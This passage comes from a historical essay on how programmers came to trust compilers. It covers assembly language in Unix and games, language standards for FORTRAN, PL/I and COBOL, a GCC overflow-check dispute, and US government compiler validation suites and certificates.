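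Some of Ritchie's reasons hadn't come up in the arguments of 1960. People outside Bell Laboratories could now change the system, and more than one university had completely rewritten the part that handled terminals. The group had also moved Unix to a different make of computer, which would have meant starting again if it had been written in assembly language. Thompson (1978), in *UNIX Implementation*, counted about 10,000 lines of C and 1,000 lines of assembly in the kernel. Of the assembly lines, 800 did things to the hardware that C couldn't express, and only 200, under 2% of the kernel, were there for speed. So the objection about control still applied to four times as much code as the objection about efficiency, though both applied to only a small part of the kernel. Even then, Ritchie noted, not everyone who built operating systems was convinced.

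### Home computers, games and what remains

Programmers of home computers in the late 1970s and 1980s worked under conditions much like those of 1954. The Commodore 64, released in 1982, had 64 kilobytes of memory and a processor that ran at about a million clock cycles a second. A European television drew 50 pictures a second, so a game had roughly 20,000 cycles to prepare each one, enough for perhaps 5,000 instructions. The processor had one accumulator and two small index registers, which made it a poor target for compilers. The BASIC that came with the machine was interpreted, and it was slow for the same reason as the interpreters of 1953.

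The economics also favoured hand coding. A publisher paid for the programming once and spread the cost over every copy sold, whereas a game that overran its 20,000 cycles jerked visibly on every customer's screen. Business software was similar for a while. Lotus wrote the 1983 release of 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet for the IBM PC, in assembly language and moved to C for the version it released in 1989.

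Faster processors and better compilers gradually changed this for games. *Doom*'s programmers wrote most of the 1993 game in C and kept assembly language for the innermost drawing loops, much as Hamming had suggested to his programmer. Chris Sawyer wrote nearly all of *RollerCoaster Tycoon* (1999) in assembly language, which was unusual enough by then that people still mention it.

Thompson's two categories still cover most of the assembly language that people write. Operating systems need some to start the machine and to switch between programs. Video decoders use a great deal of it for speed, and dav1d, a widely used decoder, contains far more assembly language than C. Cryptographers use it to control how long a calculation takes. If a program takes slightly longer for some secret keys than for others, an attacker can time it and learn something about the key. C has no way to require that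 a calculation always take the same time, and an optimising compiler may undo a programmer's attempt to ensure it, so the old complaint about losing control is still valid in cryptography.

### Reading the compiler's output

The people who built the FORTRAN compiler were the first to read its output closely. In 1956, when it began to produce fragments of programs, they often thought it had made an error, then studied the code and found it was correct. At General Motors, Ryckman recalled, scanning the object program was "great sport", and his colleagues would either marvel at the compiler or question its sanity. Mersel told the 1960 symposium that some good programmers had read FORTRAN's output and were unimpressed. They said that if it was 90% as good as the average programmer's work, "the average programmer should be fired".

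In all these cases, people were reading compiled output to judge the compiler. None of the accounts describes anyone routinely checking each program's instructions before running it. Someone judging a compiler can reasonably stop reading its output after enough good results. But programmers also read object code to find out why a program had failed or was slow, and they could stop doing that only when they had another way to find out.

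Better error messages removed some of the need to read object code, because programmers didn't have to look there for mistakes the compiler had already caught. The temporary Multics compiler originally had a single message, "ERROR", and later about half a dozen, which appeared somewhere near the faulty statement. In *The Multics PL/1 Compiler* (1969), Freiburghouse described its replacement and listed extensive diagnostics among the design aims. By 1972, according to Corbató and colleagues, the new compiler was giving programmers explanatory "sermons" on their syntax errors.

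Other mistakes show up only when the program runs. In the 1950s and 1960s, a programmer whose program crashed often got a dump, a printout of the contents of memory in octal digits. In *A Critical Comparison of Several Implementations of Programming Languages*, Boom and de Jong (1976) compared compilers on a large computer in Amsterdam and insisted that no compiler should force people to read dumps. They wanted a readable report of the program's state when it stopped, and complete checking while it ran. If a variable ends up with an impossible value in an unchecked program, any assignment to an array might have caused this by writing past the array's end, so the programmer has to suspect them all. If every array reference is checked, the programmer can rule them out and look only at statements that name the variable. Boom and de Jong pointed out that this reasoning fails if the checking is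 only 98% complete.

They also wrote that a programmer must be able to be certain that a fault lies in the program and not in the compiler. Programmers in Amsterdam had only recently gained that certainty. Users kept finding errors in the Pascal compiler until April 1975, and a new release came every six to eight weeks. Boom and de Jong knew of no errors in the August 1975 release. While users were still finding errors in a compiler, a programmer with a baffling bug had good reason to look at the object code.

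A source-level debugger lets a programmer examine a running program in terms of its source code. The compiler gives it tables showing which instructions belong to each source line and where each variable is stored. To stop at the line `SUM = X + Y`, the debugger puts a trap at the line's first instruction. If the programmer asks for X, the debugger uses the tables to find its location and type, then prints the floating-point value in decimal. The programmer never sees machine instructions such as CLA or FAD. Such debuggers became common in the 1980s. They work less well on optimised programs, because the compiler may have merged two lines or removed a variable, so many programmers turn optimisation off while they debug.

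Profilers did something similar for speed. A profiler records how often each part of a program runs or how much time it takes, for instance by noting many times a second which instruction the processor has reached. In 1969, Corbató's programmers had no feedback on how much time and space their statements used, and he wished the compiler would print an estimate beside each one. Ritchie's group had a profiler for C by 1977. He wrote that a tiny fraction of the code usually takes most of the time, and that the profiler showed programmers where careful work would be worthwhile. Anyone who still wanted to read compiled code could then read just the few dozen lines that affected speed most.

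Reading all the compiled code had become impractical anyway. In 1972 Multics contained about a million words of compiled procedures, and the team was installing 5 to 10 new or changed modules a day, averaging nearly 700 words each. Even at an optimistic ten seconds a word, reading those modules with understanding would have taken between 9 and 19 hours a day. Optimisation also made each line harder to follow. A modern compiler copies small routines into the places that call them, reorders instructions to keep the processor busy, and may process several passes of a loop at once, so the instructions for one source line are scattered among those for others. Boom and de Jong thought a good optimising compiler could already beat a good assembly programmer on a large program, though they gave no measurements.

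### When the reading stopped

Nobody seems to have surveyed programmers of the 1960s or 1970s on whether they read compiled code. The firmest evidence, which includes the module count for Multics, Thompson's line count, and the dated editions of Unix, concerns what they wrote. It shows that high-level languages had taken over two important operating systems by the early 1970s. Programmers who wrote in C could still have read the compiler's output, so this evidence doesn't establish when they stopped.

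The evidence on whether programmers read compiled output is mostly anecdotal. Backus and Ryckman described 1956 and 1957 from memory in 1978, and Backus had been wrong about the origins of his own project. Mersel's story was recorded in 1960, but it was secondhand and he gave no names. Corbató's account of the "IDIOTIC" warning dates from the time, and suggests that people on the Multics project still looked at listings in the late 1960s, at least when a program was too slow.

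Ritchie wrote that many of the most inventive contributors to Unix "do not know, and do not wish to learn" the machine's instruction set. This is the best single piece of evidence that programmers weren't reading compiled output, since people who didn't know the instruction set can't have been reading the object code. They were also writing system software, the field in which users of large machines had resisted compilers longest. But Ritchie didn't say how many of these contributors there were, and Bell Laboratories wasn't a typical workplace.

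His remark also suggests that the change came partly from new people entering programming. Few of the sources describe an experienced assembly programmer who gradually stopped checking the compiler. They more often describe newcomers who had never read machine code, such as the General Motors engineers who began writing their own programs in 1957 and the Unix contributors twenty years later. If most of the change happened this way, trust in compilers could have spread without many sceptics changing their minds.

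## Language standards as the definition of correct output

Boom and de Jong wanted programmers to be certain that a fault lay in the program, not the compiler. That requires a language definition that doesn't depend on the compiler.

FORTRAN had no standard for several years. IBM's manuals settled some questions, such as the value of 12/2*3, but no rigorous definition existed even within IBM, as Greenfield recalled in *History of Fortran Standardization* (1982). Greenfield worked for Honeywell, an IBM competitor, and chaired the group that drafted the first full FORTRAN standard. Some of IBM's compilers treated 5L as 5 times L, but a competitor building a compatible compiler had no authoritative text to check whether that was part of the language.

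### From IBM's translator to a published text

Much of the original Fortran language was a by-product of its compiler. Backus and Heising list rules that existed because the compiler could not otherwise have analysed loops well enough. The counter in a DO loop had to increase by a constant amount, and a program could not jump into the middle of a loop from outside. The IBM group never gave much thought to using the same language on different machines.

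Other manufacturers soon needed FORTRAN compilers to compete with IBM. According to Greenfield, they usually matched IBM's version and added features to attract customers, which threatened to split the language into dialects. An appendix to the American Standards Association's *American Standard FORTRAN* (1966) lists further causes of divergence, including attempts to exploit a particular computer and disagreement about what FORTRAN was.

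ALGOL started from a definition instead of a compiler. In May 1958, delegates from the Association for Computing Machinery and the German applied mathematics society GAMM met in Zürich to merge their proposals for a language independent of any machine. Backus was one of them. According to *The empire that its creator repudiated* (2026), he had already spent the summer and autumn of 1957 helping to design a language meant to replace his own. The report on ALGOL 60, which Peter Naur edited, set out the grammar in a notation that Backus had proposed. One of its rules is

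`<unsigned integer> ::= <digit> | <unsigned integer> <digit>`

The vertical bar means "or", so an unsigned integer is either a digit or an unsigned integer followed by a digit. By this rule 1 is an unsigned integer, so 12 is too, and so is 120. With enough such rules, anyone could check whether a text was grammatical ALGOL without a compiler. The report explained what the programs did in English, which was less exact. If a program contains X + F(Y) and the function F changes X, the sum depends on whether the computer fetches X before or after calling F. ALGOL users argued for years about cases like this.

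American industry chose FORTRAN over ALGOL for scientific work, and in August 1962 a committee of manufacturers and users met in New York to standardise it. Greenfield's subcommittee drafted most of the standard for the full language. Its members could direct changes to their own organisations' compilers, so the changes they agreed on were often made almost immediately. Greenfield thought these agreements did more to standardise FORTRAN than the written standard that followed. The subcommittee wrote the standard in English because it considered meaning harder to define than syntax, and a formal grammar would have helped only with syntax.

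The association approved the 39-page standard in March 1966. According to the British Computer Society's Fortran group, it was the first standard for any high-level language. Greenfield remembered that earlier draft standards had rarely needed more than one page, usually including a diagram of the screw thread.

Sometimes the language changed because a feature was too hard to define. All the compilers then under development let a program jump out of a DO loop, do some work elsewhere and jump back in. The subcommittee would have accepted a liberal version of this, but everyone tried at least twice to describe it properly and nobody succeeded, so the standard allowed only a narrower version. A loop could therefore violate the standard even if all of these compilers handled it correctly.

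### Dividing the blame

The 1966 standard applies to a "processor", meaning a compiler together with its computer. A processor conforms if it accepts the programs the standard describes and gives them the meaning the standard describes. It may also accept other programs. If a program breaks a rule, the standard gives it no interpretation, and the processor may reject it, run it or produce nonsense.

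Hand coders saved instructions by turning (a/b)(c/d) into ((a/b)c)/d, but computers round after each step, so the two forms can give slightly different answers. The FORTRAN standard let compilers rearrange arithmetic in many ways, but not by using identities that involve parentheses, so that programmers could control rounding. A FORTRAN compiler that used the hand coders' trick would therefore be in error. The standard also prohibited the kind of side effect that had troubled ALGOL users, so a programmer who wrote X + F(Y) with a function that changed X could not blame the compiler for the result.

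| Situation | FORTRAN example | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| The source has a defined meaning and the object code does something else | The compiler moves a division across parentheses | Compiler |
| The object code is right, but the programmer wanted something else | The programmer writes 12/2*3 and expects 2 | Program |
| The standard leaves a choice to the compiler | Two computers keep different numbers of digits | Neither, but results may differ between machines |
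| The standard gives the program no meaning | F changes X during X + F(Y) | Program |
| The text is unclear or mistaken | Nobody can tell which statement labels are legal | Standard |

The standard did not prescribe the range or precision of numbers. A CDC 6600 kept about 14 decimal digits, while an IBM System/360 in its ordinary precision kept six or seven. The same correct program could therefore print noticeably different answers on the two machines, even though both compilers conformed to the standard.

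A passage in the standard seemed to require that a statement label fill all five columns reserved for it or leave them all blank. Greenfield, who had chaired the group that wrote the passage, submitted a query calling it confusing. The reconvened committee ruled that blanks and leading zeros made no difference. It spent more than three years of meetings on two reports of such interpretations. The committee had to base its rulings on the standard's actual wording, even where the people who wrote it had meant something else, so compiler builders and even the language's designers no longer had the final say on what a program meant.

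### Two pages for one zero

PL/I's standardisers tried to leave less room for such queries. The draft standard specified an imaginary machine that translated a program into a simplified form and then carried it out by fixed rules. The program's meaning was whatever happened to the machine's state. Baird and Oliver, who worked for a US Navy office that also tested COBOL compilers, describe the method and the dispute it caused in *Programming Language Standards* (1977).

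The procedure could reject a program in stages. The grammar ruled out a missing pair of parentheses. Declaring X both FLOAT and FIXED satisfied the grammar but failed during translation, because a number can't be both floating-point and fixed-point. Other questions had no answer until the imaginary machine ran the program. Baird and Oliver's example is

`DECLARE A (5) INITIAL (0)`

This creates an array of five elements and gives it a list of initial values containing only a zero. INITIAL assigns the listed values in order, so only A(1) becomes zero, though many people would guess that all five elements do. To set all five, a programmer could write `INITIAL ((5)0)`, which repeats the zero five times. Critics thought it absurd that a reader had to follow nearly two pages of steps in small print to establish that the original line sets only the first element.

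They had a point, but compiling the line and running it would not have settled the matter. If the compiler happened to place the array in memory that already contained zeros, a test would show five zeros, and the programmer might conclude that the line had set them all. On another day, or with another compiler, the last four elements might contain values left over from an earlier calculation. The program would be at fault, but the programmer could establish that only by checking the language definition.

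Few working programmers would read two pages to check one declaration. Baird and Oliver report a dispute over whether a standard should serve a language's users or compiler builders, and note that users could rely on vendors' guides and textbooks. Greenfield's subcommittee had also written for compiler builders. Most users would therefore know the definition only secondhand, which is fine as long as what they learned agrees with it.

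### A check that disappeared

In C, many programmers had learned something that did not agree with it. In January 2007, felix-gcc (2007), in *assert(int+100 > int) optimized away*, complained to the developers of GCC, a widely used C compiler, that it had removed a security check. The check was

`assert(a + 100 > a);`

A check that a + 100 is greater than the integer a should stop the program if the sum is too large to store. On the computers involved, the largest ordinary integer was 2,147,483,647. If a has that value, the hardware's addition wraps around to −2,147,483,549, which is smaller than a, so the check should fail. It didn't fail in the compiled program because GCC had deleted the comparison.

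The C standard permitted the deletion because it leaves signed integer overflow undefined. The standard puts no limits on what a program does when behaviour is undefined, whereas for "implementation-defined" behaviour a compiler's makers must choose what happens and document it. If a + 100 doesn't overflow, it is greater than a and the check passes. If it does overflow, the compiler may do anything, including letting the check pass. The compiler can therefore treat the check as always true and remove it. GCC's maintainers closed the report as invalid.

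They also showed how to write the check lawfully:

`if (a > INT_MAX - 100) abort();`

INT_MAX is the largest value an int can hold. Subtracting 100 from it cannot overflow, so the comparison is always defined and the compiler has to keep it. The test now comes before the addition that could overflow instead of after it.

felix-gcc accepted that overflow might produce any number, even 23, but argued that once GCC had produced a negative number it had no business skipping a test for negative numbers. Ian Lance Taylor, another participant, replied that this treated overflow as implementation-defined. He was right about the standard. A stronger complaint was that a great deal of existing code contained such checks. One participant had asked the C programmers he knew, some with more than 20 years' experience, and all of them expected overflow to wrap around. That is hardly a proper survey, but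 it suggests that experts could be wrong about the definition they were relying on.

The maintainers mainly defended the rule by saying that it let GCC produce faster code, especially in loops. felix-gcc timed a few small programs with GCC's `-fwrapv` option, which makes overflow wrap around, and found no real slowdown. Taylor answered that others had found one on SPEC, a standard set of benchmark programs, but gave no figures. Drea Pinski, a GCC developer, also argued that changing the default would penalise people who had written their checks correctly. This is a fair argument about blame, but it doesn't help the users of a program whose author wrote the checks incorrectly.

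A message on an Openwall mailing list (2019) reported that clang, another C compiler, also removed the check at a high optimisation level but kept it without optimisation. For several versions GCC could warn about this deletion, but version 8 no longer did so in this case. GCC's developers recommended an option that detects overflows while the program runs, which helps only if somebody tests the program with a number large enough to overflow.

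Someone reviewing the source code would see a security check that the object code did not contain. Reading the object code would have revealed the problem, so here a programmer missed it by trusting the compiler, even though the compiler was correct.

### Incompatible compilers and moving standards

The COBOL documents caused confusion even about ordinary statements. CODASYL, the body that developed COBOL, published specifications and changed them many times a year. Manufacturers were reluctant to keep up with the changes, so they implemented only parts of statements and broke rules when it suited them. Baird and Oliver write that the resulting compilers were basically incompatible, even though they came from the same specifications.

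The first American COBOL standard, in 1968, fixed one version of the language. Most compilers had to change to match it, and some customers had so much code to convert that manufacturers supplied conversion programs. The justification was that customers would not have to convert again. The 1974 standard introduced 56 incompatible changes. Of these, 44 affected existing statements, and 12 defined things that the 1968 standard had left to each manufacturer.

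Some of the changes fixed flaws in the 1968 standard. It had let manufacturers choose the kind of key that a program used to find records in a random-access file, so programs that used such files could never have been portable. Other changes were harder to defend. The 1974 standard replaced the EXAMINE statement with INSPECT, although Baird and Oliver thought the committee could have extended EXAMINE to do the same work. It also dropped the NOTE statement, so programmers who had used it to comment their code had to convert those comments. The count of 56 changes doesn't show how many programs each one affected.

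FORTRAN had the opposite problem. Its proposed revision had only 10 known conflicts with the 1966 standard, but most compilers had by then gone far beyond that standard. Users eagerly adopted manufacturers' extensions, many of which were useful. The standard allowed this, since a compiler could accept extra features and still conform. But the meaning of a program that used an extension depended on one manufacturer's compiler, as it had for IBM's early customers.

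Even a claim to follow the standard meant little. Minutes from a February 1968 committee meeting record that such claims were mostly "on the lips of salesmen", and that many compiler builders only thought they knew what the standard contained. The printed standard also differed from the text that members had voted on, because editors had changed some instances of "A or B" to "A and B" for style. The committee had considered acceptance tests in the early 1960s but lacked the staff, and the US government later took on that work.

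### Source code as the program

The main purpose of these standards was portability. The 1966 standard put the interchange of programs first among its criteria, and ANSI's *American National Standard Programming Language FORTRAN* (1978) gives portability as its purpose. Federal agencies cared about portability because, under the government's purchasing rules, a computer could be replaced with one of a completely different make. But users were still spending millions of dollars a year converting supposedly portable COBOL, according to Baird and Oliver. They concluded that a language standard was necessary for portability but far from sufficient. Programs also depended on the operating system and much else that no language standard covered. A standard may not even have been necessary. Ritchie's group moved Unix to another make of computer more than a decade before C had a standard, though it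 helped that the same laboratory controlled both the compiler and the program.

A language definition also gave people a reason to regard the source code as the program. Without one, programmers could be sure what some FORTRAN meant only by running it or reading the object code, and a new release of the compiler might change the answer without warning. With a definition, which requests in ordinary English lack, programmers can work out the meaning from the source, and the object code is one of many acceptable translations. They can discard it and recompile on a different computer, and if the results are wrong, they can use the definition to tell whether the program or the compiler is at fault. This works only for programs that stay within the standard. If a program uses a manufacturer's extension or lets a signed integer overflow, its source code does not fully determine what it will do.

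## Government validation suites and certificates

In the 1960s, customers had no easy way to check a manufacturer's claim that its compiler followed a language standard. The US government especially needed to check, because it bought computers from many manufacturers and wanted to move programs between them. It used validation suites, which were fixed sets of test programs with known correct results. By the late 1970s, any manufacturer that wanted to sell a COBOL compiler to a federal agency had to submit it for testing.

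### From test problems to a purchasing rule

People planned to test COBOL compilers before COBOL had a standard. Baird and Oliver trace the idea to 15 January 1963, when a task group of the American Standards Association took on the job of writing test problems at its first meeting. In April 1967 the Air Force issued a contract for a testing system. That August the Navy set up a group to encourage the use of COBOL, which led to a study of whether testing compilers was feasible. Grace Hopper, a Navy reserve officer who had promoted automatic coding in the 1950s, directed the programmers who wrote the Navy's first working tests. Version 4 of their "audit routines", released in December 1969, had 55 programs on 18,000 punched cards and could test the full standard.

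The Electronic Systems Division's *User's Manual COBOL Compiler Validation System* (1970) describes a more elaborate system built by the Air Force's contractor. The system kept the tests in a file, along with details of each computer, and assembled test programs on request. Its designers worked only from the text of the standard and ignored how existing compilers behaved. Because those compilers were still "far from standard", the system included a program for removing statements that a compiler couldn't handle.

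In December 1970, the Defense Department asked the Navy to combine the better features of the two systems. The National Bureau of Standards, which looked after federal computing standards, later delegated government-wide testing to the Defense Department, and the Navy's Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service took over the work. In November 1975, the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, published a regulation requiring every COBOL compiler that entered the federal inventory to undergo validation. Vendors had 12 months to correct any deviations, so a compiler could fail some of the tests and still be on sale to the government for a year.

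### How a validation worked

An audit routine was an ordinary program that checked its own results. The following lines are an illustration in FORTRAN and do not come from any suite:

```
      X = 5.0
      Y = 2.0
      SUM = X + Y
      IF (SUM - 7.0) 20, 10, 20
```

The IF statement jumps to statement 10 if SUM − 7 is zero and to statement 20 otherwise. Statement 10 would print "pass" and statement 20 "fail". The test depends on the compiler translating IF correctly. If a faulty compiler made every IF behave as if the value were zero, this test would pass whatever the value of SUM, and so would every other test written this way. Suites therefore tested the simplest features first and used only those features to check the rest.

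The testers compiled and ran each routine on the vendor's computer. If the compiler rejected a feature, they deleted the test that used it and repeated the run so they could still test the other features. The testing service then wrote a summary report, which the government could publish.

IBM's FORTRAN IV H Extended compiler came through this almost perfectly. The Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *FORTRAN Compiler Validation Summary Report* (1977) records a single failure. The compiler rejected two one-line function definitions that made no use of their own arguments, such as

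`IFON01(IDON01) = 32767`

This function returns 32767 whatever number the program gives it. The standard allowed such a definition, but few programmers would want one. The testers deleted the two tests, recompiled the routine and found no wrong results. They ran the whole suite twice, with and without the compiler's optimisation.

Control Data's COBOL 5.1 compiler did less well. The Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service's *COBOL Compiler Validation Summary Report* (January 1978) lists seven failures.

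| Failure | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| The compiler treated the word COPY in a comment as a command | Compiling |
| It rejected a valid description of a data item (a letter, a blank and a digit) | Compiling |
| It left in place a comment that it should have removed | Compiling |
| DISPLAY changed the layout of numbers | Running |
| STOP QUOTE did not show a quotation mark on the operator's screen | Running |
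| A program that specified a file's character code went into a loop | Running |
| An instruction setting the bottom margin of a page had no effect | Running |

The testers found the COPY failure by accident. Five of the suite's programs included the words "COPY REPLACING" in a comment describing what they tested, and the compiler mistook the words for a COPY statement and reported an error. The programs worked once the testers told the compiler to ignore the error. The last four failures are more worrying because the compiler accepted the programs, but they then ran incorrectly. For example, a ten-digit item containing 0123456789 appeared as two blanks followed by 123456789. A program reading that output as an account number could go wrong.

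IBM's OS/VS COBOL compiler had many more failures, but they mattered less. A second *COBOL Compiler Validation Summary Report* (April 1978) from the Federal COBOL Compiler Testing Service lists one wrong result, in a statement that filled a non-integer numeric field with a repeated character, and 31 entries about warnings. The federal standard divided COBOL into four levels so that small computers could support only part of the language. A compiler had to be able to warn programmers about features above a chosen level. IBM's compiler mostly failed to give these warnings and sometimes gave them wrongly.

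IBM's COBOL compiler gave one wrong result, while Control Data's had four failures in running programs, even though IBM's did more than four times as badly on a simple count. IBM's compiler was also tested with a newer version of the suite that had special tests for the warnings. Control Data's apparently had not had to take those tests three months earlier. To compare the two compilers, a buyer had to read the reports.

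### What a certificate covered

A compiler that satisfied the rules received a certificate valid for about a year. The General Services Administration's *Certificate of Validation* (1986) for a Cray supercomputer compiler is dated 7 October 1986 and expires on 1 November 1987. It states that no errors from a previous validation remain and that the compiler "therefore" conforms to the federal standard. This doesn't follow, since the latest test could have found new errors. Somebody presumably also used the wrong form, because the certificate describes the compiler as a COBOL compiler and cites the COBOL standard, but names the product as CFT, Cray's FORTRAN compiler.

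The Cray certificate covered the version tested and later releases during the year, even though a new release can introduce errors. The testing service warned in its 1978 reports that vendors changed their compilers several times a year. Each report applied only to one version of a compiler on one computer and operating system. The government would not vouch for the reports' accuracy or completeness and did not want vendors to use them for publicity.

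*Programming Languages and Database Language SQL Validated Processor List* (Kailey, 1991) gives the government's then-current list of tested compilers and the rules for staying on it. A compiler needed a test within the past 12 months and could not still contain an error from the previous test. NIST, the successor to the National Bureau of Standards, could waive the annual test if the compiler had passed without errors, the suite had not changed, and the vendor certified in writing that neither the compiler nor its supporting software had changed. Vendors could also certify that a compiler gave the same results on other computers.

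The list had a column for compilers with known nonconformities, and IBM's mainframe compiler VS COBOL II was among them. It was still eligible for federal purchase, and customers could get the report to find out what was wrong with it. Certification meant that a vendor had submitted to testing and had to correct the errors found, but a certified compiler could still have known errors as well as unknown ones.

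### What the tests left out

The most surprising omission from the COBOL suite was arithmetic expressions. In 1976, the National Bureau of Standards ruled that each manufacturer could decide how many digits a compiler kept in the middle of a calculation. Suppose a program contains

`COMPUTE X ROUNDED = 1 / 3 * 3`

and X has two decimal places. A compiler that keeps two places throughout calculates 0.33 × 3 and stores 0.99. One that keeps six places gets 0.999999 and stores 1.00. Under the ruling, both are correct. As nobody could say what the right answer was, the testing service removed every COMPUTE statement, and every IF statement containing an arithmetic expression, from the suite. It still tested statements such as ADD and DIVIDE, but a certificate for a business language said nothing about how a compiler handled formulas. The service also left out COBOL's communication features, partly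 because so many questions about their meaning were still waiting for an answer from the standards committee.

These gaps came from the standard, and better test programs could not have filled them. Other omissions were deliberate. The Air Force's designers included no incorrect programs, because a program that failed to compile or crashed would have made the other results hard to interpret. A compiler could therefore accept many incorrect programs and still pass. The designers also ignored manufacturers' extensions, although many real programs used them. Efficiency had been programmers' main worry about compilers in 1954, but the tests made no attempt to distinguish efficient compilers from inefficient ones. A compiler whose programs ran ten times too slowly could have passed every test.

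Even within the standard, the suites could cover only a sample. If a language had only 30 possible statements, there would be 30⁵, or 24.3 million, sequences of five. The Air Force's designers tested each form of a statement with a selection of data types and admitted that the selection was a matter of judgement. Such tests are good at finding features that a manufacturer has left out and places where it has misread the standard. They are much less likely to find an error that occurs only when two features are used together, especially in an optimising compiler, which may treat a statement differently depending on the surrounding code.

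A sample chosen in this way also can't give an error rate. A compiler that passes 99% of the tests doesn't necessarily translate 99% of programs correctly, because the tests aren't a random selection of the programs people write. The government also sold the COBOL and FORTRAN suites on magnetic tape, so a vendor could run every test beforehand and fix the failures. This improved the compiler on the tested features but made the official result a poor guide to the others.

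### FORTRAN, Pascal and Ada

The National Bureau of Standards began designing its own FORTRAN tests in 1966, the year of the first FORTRAN standard. Betty Holberton, one of the six original programmers of the wartime ENIAC computer, led the work with Elizabeth Parker. A contractor wrote the first version in 1967, and the Bureau spent years checking, replacing and reorganising the tests. *NBS FORTRAN Test Programs* (Holberton and Parker, 1973) describes the resulting 116 test units, which filled about 14,500 cards. Compiling and running all of them took less than 15 minutes, not counting card reading and printing.

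The tests had to work on almost any computer, so the Bureau compared the specifications of 40 compilers and designed for an imaginary one that combined their tightest limits. The programs tested input and output first, because every other test needed them to report its results. They also tested features that were not yet universal in 1966, such as the constant 26E1, which writes 260 with an exponent but no decimal point, but later tests didn't rely on those features.

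Holberton and Parker list several possible causes of an unexpected result. The compiler might contain an error, or its makers might have deliberately implemented a feature differently. The test program might also contain an error, or its writers might have misread the standard. Or the standard might be so unclear that both interpretations were reasonable. After a failed test, someone therefore had to go back to the text of the standard to decide who was wrong.

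They also acknowledged the limits of a clean result, since their programs assumed that the compiler mostly worked and no set of tests could cover every interaction of FORTRAN's statements. Most of the units were small programs that ran straight through from beginning to end. Some tested DO loops, but such simple programs exercised little of the optimisation that had made the original FORTRAN compiler so complicated. The foreword to the National Bureau of Standards' *NBS FORTRAN Test Programs*, the published edition of October 1974, rules out any measurement of the compiler's performance or the efficiency of its object code.

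The Navy also had a FORTRAN suite, apparently the one used to test IBM's compiler in 1977. *Validation Suite Report* (Wood, 1988), prepared for an online forum, collected what compiler builders knew about such suites. The forum's moderator added that the Navy's suite was "quite easy to pass", while the Bureau's tested awkward features well. This is one expert's recollection, but it suggests that a pass could mean different things depending on the suite, even for the same language.

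Pascal's suite came from the University of Tasmania and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. One early version had 318 tests. Unlike the Air Force's COBOL tests, these included programs that a good compiler had to reject because they broke the rules of the language. The British Standards Institution ran the testing service, and according to Wood, the US government adopted it in 1986.

Ada had the strictest scheme. The Defense Department had commissioned the language to replace the many others in its weapons and control systems, and planned the tests before any compilers were for sale. The suite in use in 1991 had more than 4,000 tests, including many incorrect programs. For several years, the department also owned the "Ada" trademark and could stop a vendor from using the name for a compiler that had not passed.

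| Language | Source of the suite | Could a compiler with known failures get a certificate in 1991? |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL | US Navy and Air Force | Yes, if the vendor corrected them within 12 months |
| Fortran | US government | Yes, on the same terms |
| Pascal | University of Tasmania and National Physical Laboratory | Yes, on the same terms |
| Ada | US Defense Department | No, it had to pass every applicable test |

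The word "applicable" allowed exceptions, since a test might require a kind of number or file that the computer didn't support. Ada's testers also withdrew dozens of tests after finding that the tests were wrong. Still, a vendor could not sell an Ada compiler with a list of faults and a promise to correct them.

All four schemes depended mainly on the government's power as a customer. Under the 1991 rules, an agency could reject a bid that offered an untested compiler, or hold a vendor in default if it failed to deliver a tested one. Some agencies accepted a letter from NIST showing that the vendor had booked a test. But no law stopped a company from selling an untested compiler to a bank or a university. The Ada rules affected more programmers because the Defense Department also required Ada, at least in principle, for most of its new software.

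### The end of federal testing

NIST was still offering Fortran validation in August 1993, when it issued a new manual, the *1978 Fortran Compiler Validation System User's Guide*. Federal testing of languages wound down over the next few years, apparently mainly because the government changed how it bought computers. The Clinger–Cohen Act of 1996 ended the General Services Administration's central control over computer purchases, and the regulations that had required validation lapsed in August of that year. Another 1996 law required agencies to use industry standards where they could, instead of writing their own. At about the same time, NIST stopped testing SQL database products, and vendors began to certify their own.

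Ada testing survived by moving out of the government. The Defense Department dropped its requirement to use the language in 1997 and closed its Ada office the following year. Compiler vendors then paid for an independent authority to maintain the tests, and an international standard published in 1999 set out how laboratories should use them. Customers can still ask for a certificate, but they now have to decide whether to insist on one.

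Companies were also selling test suites for other languages alongside the government's. Wood lists several for C, including one from Plum Hall for $10,000 and one from a Dutch company with more than 2,000 tests in about 600 programs. Compiler developers bought these to find their own errors, though they didn't need a certificate. Developers of GnuCOBOL, a free compiler, still run the government's old COBOL 85 tests on it.

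### Whether validation created trust

Programmers began to rely on FORTRAN and C compilers before an official body had tested them. FORTRAN was already in wide use on the IBM 704 by 1958. The Bureau started designing its tests in 1966, and the validation of IBM's compiler described above took place in 1977. Programmers had relied on C for well over a decade before it had an official standard to test against.

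Ada, by contrast, had demanding tests from the start, and compilers with known failures could not get a certificate. Yet programmers outside defence, aviation and a few similar fields mostly chose other languages. This suggests that certificates were neither necessary nor sufficient for programmers to adopt a compiler. It doesn't show that the tests were useless, because people choose a language for many reasons.

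Validation mainly addressed whether programs could be moved between machines. A purchasing officer in 1978 wanted to know whether the agency's COBOL programs would still work after it replaced a Control Data machine with an IBM one, and the testing service's reports helped by listing the features likely to cause trouble. A programmer who stops reading object code is instead relying on the compiler to translate a particular program correctly. According to NIST's 1993 guide, validation results indicate whether individual features of the language are usable, but not how usable the compiler is as a whole.

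There is a better case that validation improved compilers and so gave people a sounder reason for the trust they already had. NIST's *FORTRAN Test Programs*, a later history of Holberton and Parker's work, argues that eligibility for federal purchases gave vendors a strong incentive to follow the standard. That is plausible, since the government was a large customer and the deadlines applied to specific faults. Vendors also all took the same tests, so a failure was harder to dismiss as one reviewer's opinion. At least some compiler builders took pride in their results. Shapiro, in *COBOL compilers*, recalled that his team's compiler was among the first 1974-standard compilers to go through federal testing, and that the testers found "only four problems".

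The compilers do seem to have improved. The Air Force's manual described them as far from standard in 1970, whereas the two COBOL compilers tested in early 1978 had five failures between them in running programs. But nobody ran the same tests on the same compilers before and after the purchasing rule. The standard had also changed in 1974, manufacturers had gained experience, and private customers wanted portable programs too. The rule also gave manufacturers a reason to fix only the errors that the suite tested for. IBM would have had to spend time on functions that ignored their arguments, but could have put off fixing an error that broke real programs if no test detected it.

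Vendors needed far larger suites for their own use. An engineer quoted by Wood helped design one for Hewlett-Packard's FORTRAN compiler in about 1984. It had around 6,000 tests and 750,000 lines of code, roughly 50 times as many lines as the Bureau's. Hewlett-Packard kept it inside the company, so customers benefited from the testing but got no certificate or published list of failures.

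## How often compilers produce wrong code

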